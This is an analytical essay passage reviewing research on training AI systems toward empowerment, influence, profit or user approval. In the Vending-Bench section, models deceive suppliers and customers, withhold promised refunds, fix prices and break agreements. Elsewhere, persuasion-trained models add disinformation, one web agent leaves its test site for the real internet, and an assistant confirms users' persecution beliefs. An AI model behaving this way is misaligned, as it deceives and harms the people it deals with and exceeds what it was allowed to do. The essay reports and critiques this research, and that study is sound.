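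The method starts from finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and looks at the *tokens* that follow, which are words or pieces of words. Let $\ell_{1:n}$ be the text before the cut, and let $\hat\pi$ be the probability that a language model gives to the next $i$ tokens. The assistant learns to reproduce the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta.$$

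The probability of the whole continuation has to be above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose Ruth is writing to her landlord and has typed "Thank". The table gives invented probabilities for the words she writes next.

| Next word | Probability, given the words before it | Probability of the whole continuation |
|---|---|---|
| you | 98% | 98% |
| for | 95% | 93% |
| your | 90% | 84% |
| letter | 30% | 25% |
| about | 40% | 10% |
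| the | 60% | 6% |

If $\eta$ is 0.32, the cut-off is 80%, so the assistant learns to add "you for your" and leave the rest to Ruth. If $\eta$ is 4, the cut-off is 6.25%, and the assistant also adds "letter about". The researchers used 0.32 in the simulations they describe in most detail. They used 4 in their study with people because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it, so the two sets of results come from assistants that stop at quite different points.

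In the simulations, a larger language model took the programmer's role and tried to solve 554 competition problems. In each of up to fifty rounds, it could accept or reject the assistant's suggestion and then add at most ten tokens of its own. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests. It compares Empower with the same assistant after ordinary training on the next 20 tokens of each program, and with the better of two untrained versions.

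| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Best untrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

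In the table in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Empower did best in every row. The paper's original abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the rates in the table give gains of 31% to 191% over the version trained on 20 tokens, averaging about 107%. The 192% figure looks like the largest single gain, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version omits it.

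The fine-tuned baseline was also weak. With Llama 70B as the programmer, ordinary fine-tuning made all three assistants worse. For these assistants, Empower's gains over the best untrained version were 10%, 66% and 43%, and the 10% gain is within the margin of error.

The researchers then asked 18 people to solve one of two programming problems. Each person worked alone for 25 minutes and then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. The assistants were Llama 8B trained with Empower and the same model without that training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

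| | Empower | Untrained model, capped |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy it more in practice | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) preferred Empower to the alternative (one-sided p = 0.015). Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate, though they accepted fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. Eleven of the 18 found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

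This is good evidence that the programmers liked an assistant that interrupted them less. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective, because they might have liked an assistant just as much if a different objective had made it brief. In simulations, Empower beat versions trained to make short suggestions, but nobody tested those versions with people.

### What predictability leaves out

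Empower uses an upper limit on how much the programmer can bring about, rather than calculating that quantity directly. The effective empowerment of her next token is the information it carries about the later text, which can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself. An easily predicted token therefore carries little information, and the assistant can write it without taking much control from her.

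A token that is hard to predict doesn't always reflect an important choice. A programmer may be choosing between two methods of solving the problem, or just deciding whether to call a variable "total" or "sum". If the later state is the full text, it contains the token, so each choice counts according to how hard it is to guess. To tell which choice is important, the assistant would need to know how each one affects the finished program.

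Predictable choices can matter too. The paper suggests extending the method to agents that take whatever action a person would predictably take. If Ruth renews the same expensive insurance every March, a model will predict the renewal with great confidence, and such an agent would renew it for her. She would then no longer see a habit she might have reconsidered. In her letters to her daughter, the most predictable words may be "I miss you", which she would probably rather write herself.

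Empower also works one token at a time and doesn't measure what the person will be able to do afterwards. The early empowerment assistants in grid worlds tried to measure how moving a block would change where someone could go. Empower replaces that measurement with a rule that works on ordinary text, without simulations or human ratings. This makes it practical, but its results don't show what an assistant trained on a fuller measure of empowerment would do.

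These results also don't show that the programmers were better off. A preference after 15 minutes is a partial measure of welfare, like any other rating. The paper doesn't report whether people solved their problem more often or sooner with Empower, and the study was too short to show whether they would understand their own code a month later.

### Measuring an agent's own empowerment

The paper on Empower acknowledges that an assistant trained to empower itself instead of its user would be a general power-seeker. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures an agent's own effective empowerment but does not train any agent to increase it. The researchers aim to assess what agents can do without writing tasks or marking the results.

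The method takes the contrastive learning that Myers and colleagues used on grids and adapts it to written records of what an agent saw and did. In two kinds of puzzle where the exact answer could be computed, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

Song and colleagues then compared four models on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward for completing tasks, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shop, there was no relation, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not navigating the site. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

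The exceptions are the most useful results for anyone considering training on such a measure. On the copy of Reddit, one model failed most of its tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In 40% of its runs, it had left the site for the real internet, where it could reach many pages unrelated to the task. In a test of customer service for a retailer, the smallest models had the highest empowerment scores because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.

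These are real cases of options that nobody wants. Song and colleagues concede the general point with an example similar to Ruth's restaurants: one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. They only measured empowerment, so the model that wandered wasn't trying to raise its score, but a model trained on that score would have had a reason to wander.

The measure may be more useful as an alarm. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage a shop. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure also shows the size of the estimator's errors. If Ruth's agent gained access to an account she never meant to give it, a jump like this could alert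 her before it moved any money.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

Influence over other people is also a means to other ends. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to gain it. Each model wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, or social media posts about news stories, based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

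For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of both messages.

The table gives the results of training with text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, found each kind of harmful content.

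| Task and model | Gain | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
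| | | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of these ten comparisons. In one example, a product description didn't mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained model advertised it as silicone. In another, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model put the number at 80 in its post.

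The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour. These are percentages of the original rates, which makes the increases sound larger. All three figures are for the Qwen model in the table, whose rate of disinformation rose by about three posts in a hundred.

The abstract's other pairings combine results from different models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3-point gain came from the Llama model trained without text feedback, whose misrepresentation rose 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the Llama model in the table and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote gain came from Llama, but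 both increases came from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points.

Some of the results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose by nearly a fifth on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

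The gain in sales carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's product description over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But this shows only that the new pitches were more attractive. Most of them contained no misrepresentation that the checker could find, so false claims can't account for most of the wins. The comparison with an untrained model also can't separate the effect of selecting winners from the effect of further training.

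Lang and colleagues analysed the same mechanism for raters who see only part of what happened. The simulated buyers saw the pitch but not the product, so the model was not penalised for inventing details. El and Zou note that real people can check claims against what they already know and may punish a fabrication. However, a buyer who unwraps a watch and finds that its case is plastic learns this only after the sale has counted towards the model's score.

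In this study, the principal is the seller, the candidate or the account owner, and the people misled are bystanders. The study doesn't establish that the principals would have welcomed the result. A seller who wants more sales may not want to break consumer protection law to get them, and sales figures don't include any fine for doing so.

### Being told to make money

Vending-Bench shows what models do when told to pursue money. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent in this Andon Labs test runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with disruptions. It starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The test doesn't train the models on that balance. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the instructions were to do "whatever it takes to maximise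 your bank balance".

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., found that Opus 4.6 had colluded on prices, deceived other players, exploited a player in a desperate situation, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it.

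Later models varied in their use of these tactics. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 had dropped all of them except price-fixing, which it used less often, and that it performed worse. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that several of the tactics had returned in Claude Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations by the same company, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

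In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending machine simulation, with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that it signed price-fixing deals with rivals, secretly undercut them, and broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models did.

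According to TechFeed, Opus 5 earned its record $11,182 running a business alone. Many reports credit the record to the agreements it broke, but those were part of a separate competition against rivals. Opus 5 came second there with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with roughly $7,400. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't scrupulous either. It proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

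It is unclear whether dishonesty increased earnings in these tests. Opus 4.8 was more honest and earned less, but Andon Labs also found that at its highest effort setting it had to condense its memory more than twice as often as its predecessor, which could have hurt its results. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, citing Andon Labs' results to say that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison. If he is right, two models given the same instruction behaved very differently, so the instruction alone can't explain the deception.

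The wording of the instruction also matters. Someone who tells an agent to do whatever it takes has arguably asked for hard bargaining, but not for fraud. Ruth would probably ask her agent to build up her savings, and she would expect it to understand that she doesn't want to cheat her landlord. The test can't show how well a model understands this, because a balance built on unpaid refunds scores the same as one earned honestly.

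It is also unclear whether the models took the business seriously. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 realized it was in a simulation, and Retail Systems reports the same of the models in the later test. A model may treat simulated customers as part of a game and still be honest with real ones, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. But developers can't rely on this, because a model that mistook Ruth's real landlord for a simulated one would lie to him too.

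### Approval as a stand-in for welfare

Most developers of assistants try to target welfare directly, relying heavily on what people say they like, rather than aiming at money or options. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people approve of when they use an assistant for real tasks. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations on its Claude.ai service, using a tool that groups and summarises conversations to protect people's privacy.

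One study looked for *situational disempowerment*. By its definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This has little to do with how many options a person has, since a false belief can disempower someone with a large fortune, and a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of his situation. Judging how disempowered someone is requires some idea of what they value, so the concept is closer to a measure of welfare than to empowerment in bits.

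It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, and whether the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. Even the most common severe form, a potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

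Some users asked for help with a romance over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The assistant wrote complete messages for them, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. The users seemed to send these messages almost unchanged. In other conversations, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that someone was persecuting them. There was also some evidence of actual harm, as a few users came back and said they regretted messages the assistant had drafted, which no longer seemed to them like their own.

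Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. They became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust the assistant more.

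Suppose Ruth asks an assistant how to tell her daughter that she feels neglected. It writes a fluent message that conveys her hurt, and she gratefully clicks the thumbs up. The developers receive that rating, but they never see the hurt reply her daughter sends the next day. A model trained on many such ratings would learn to write more messages like this one.

The study measured ratings but didn't train models on them, so it doesn't show that such training causes the pattern. Sharma and colleagues did test one part of the training process, the *preference model*, which is the learned reward function in RLHF. On artificial prompts, even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer, and it didn't reliably discourage such answers.

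High ratings could also mean that some people want to defer and are right to. A person in a crisis may be better off with a clear script than with questions about her values. People who rate conversations also differ from those who don't, so the ratings may not represent all users. The study is strong evidence that approval can diverge from other plausible measures of how well a conversation served someone. It is much weaker evidence against aiming at welfare, because an objective that also included what users thought a month later might have rated the same conversations lower.

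### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains one language model on a means and a matched model on welfare, then compares the outcomes for the principal. The simulations compared Empower with an untrained model and with copies trained to imitate text, and the human study compared it with an untrained model. No version learned from programmers' ratings or from whether their programs worked. El and Zou trained models on influence but trained none on the interests of the seller or the buyers. Vending-Bench and the analysis of Claude.ai compare finished models or conversations, which differ in many ways besides their objectives.

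The closest matches to this comparison are experiments in small games. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared helpers trained to increase another agent's range of choices with helpers trained to increase its reward. The experiments on bystanders compared assistants that served a user's goal with assistants that served her empowerment. In both cases the one being helped was a program with a known goal, so the researchers could check the outcome exactly, which isn't possible for Ruth because her goal isn't recorded.

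A coding assistant would be a practical place to start. Researchers could train three copies of one model: one with Empower, one on programmers' ratings, and one on whether the finished programs work and the programmers can still modify them a week later. All three copies would need to make suggestions of similar length and frequency, because the programmers in the existing study may simply have liked being interrupted less. The researchers would have to judge the copies by something none of them had been trained on, such as how the programmers' work was going some months later.

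They would also need more than 18 people. If one copy were better for 60% of programmers, they would need about 200 programmers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the programmers could say how the assistant had affected them, but someone would have to ask the people who use their software separately.
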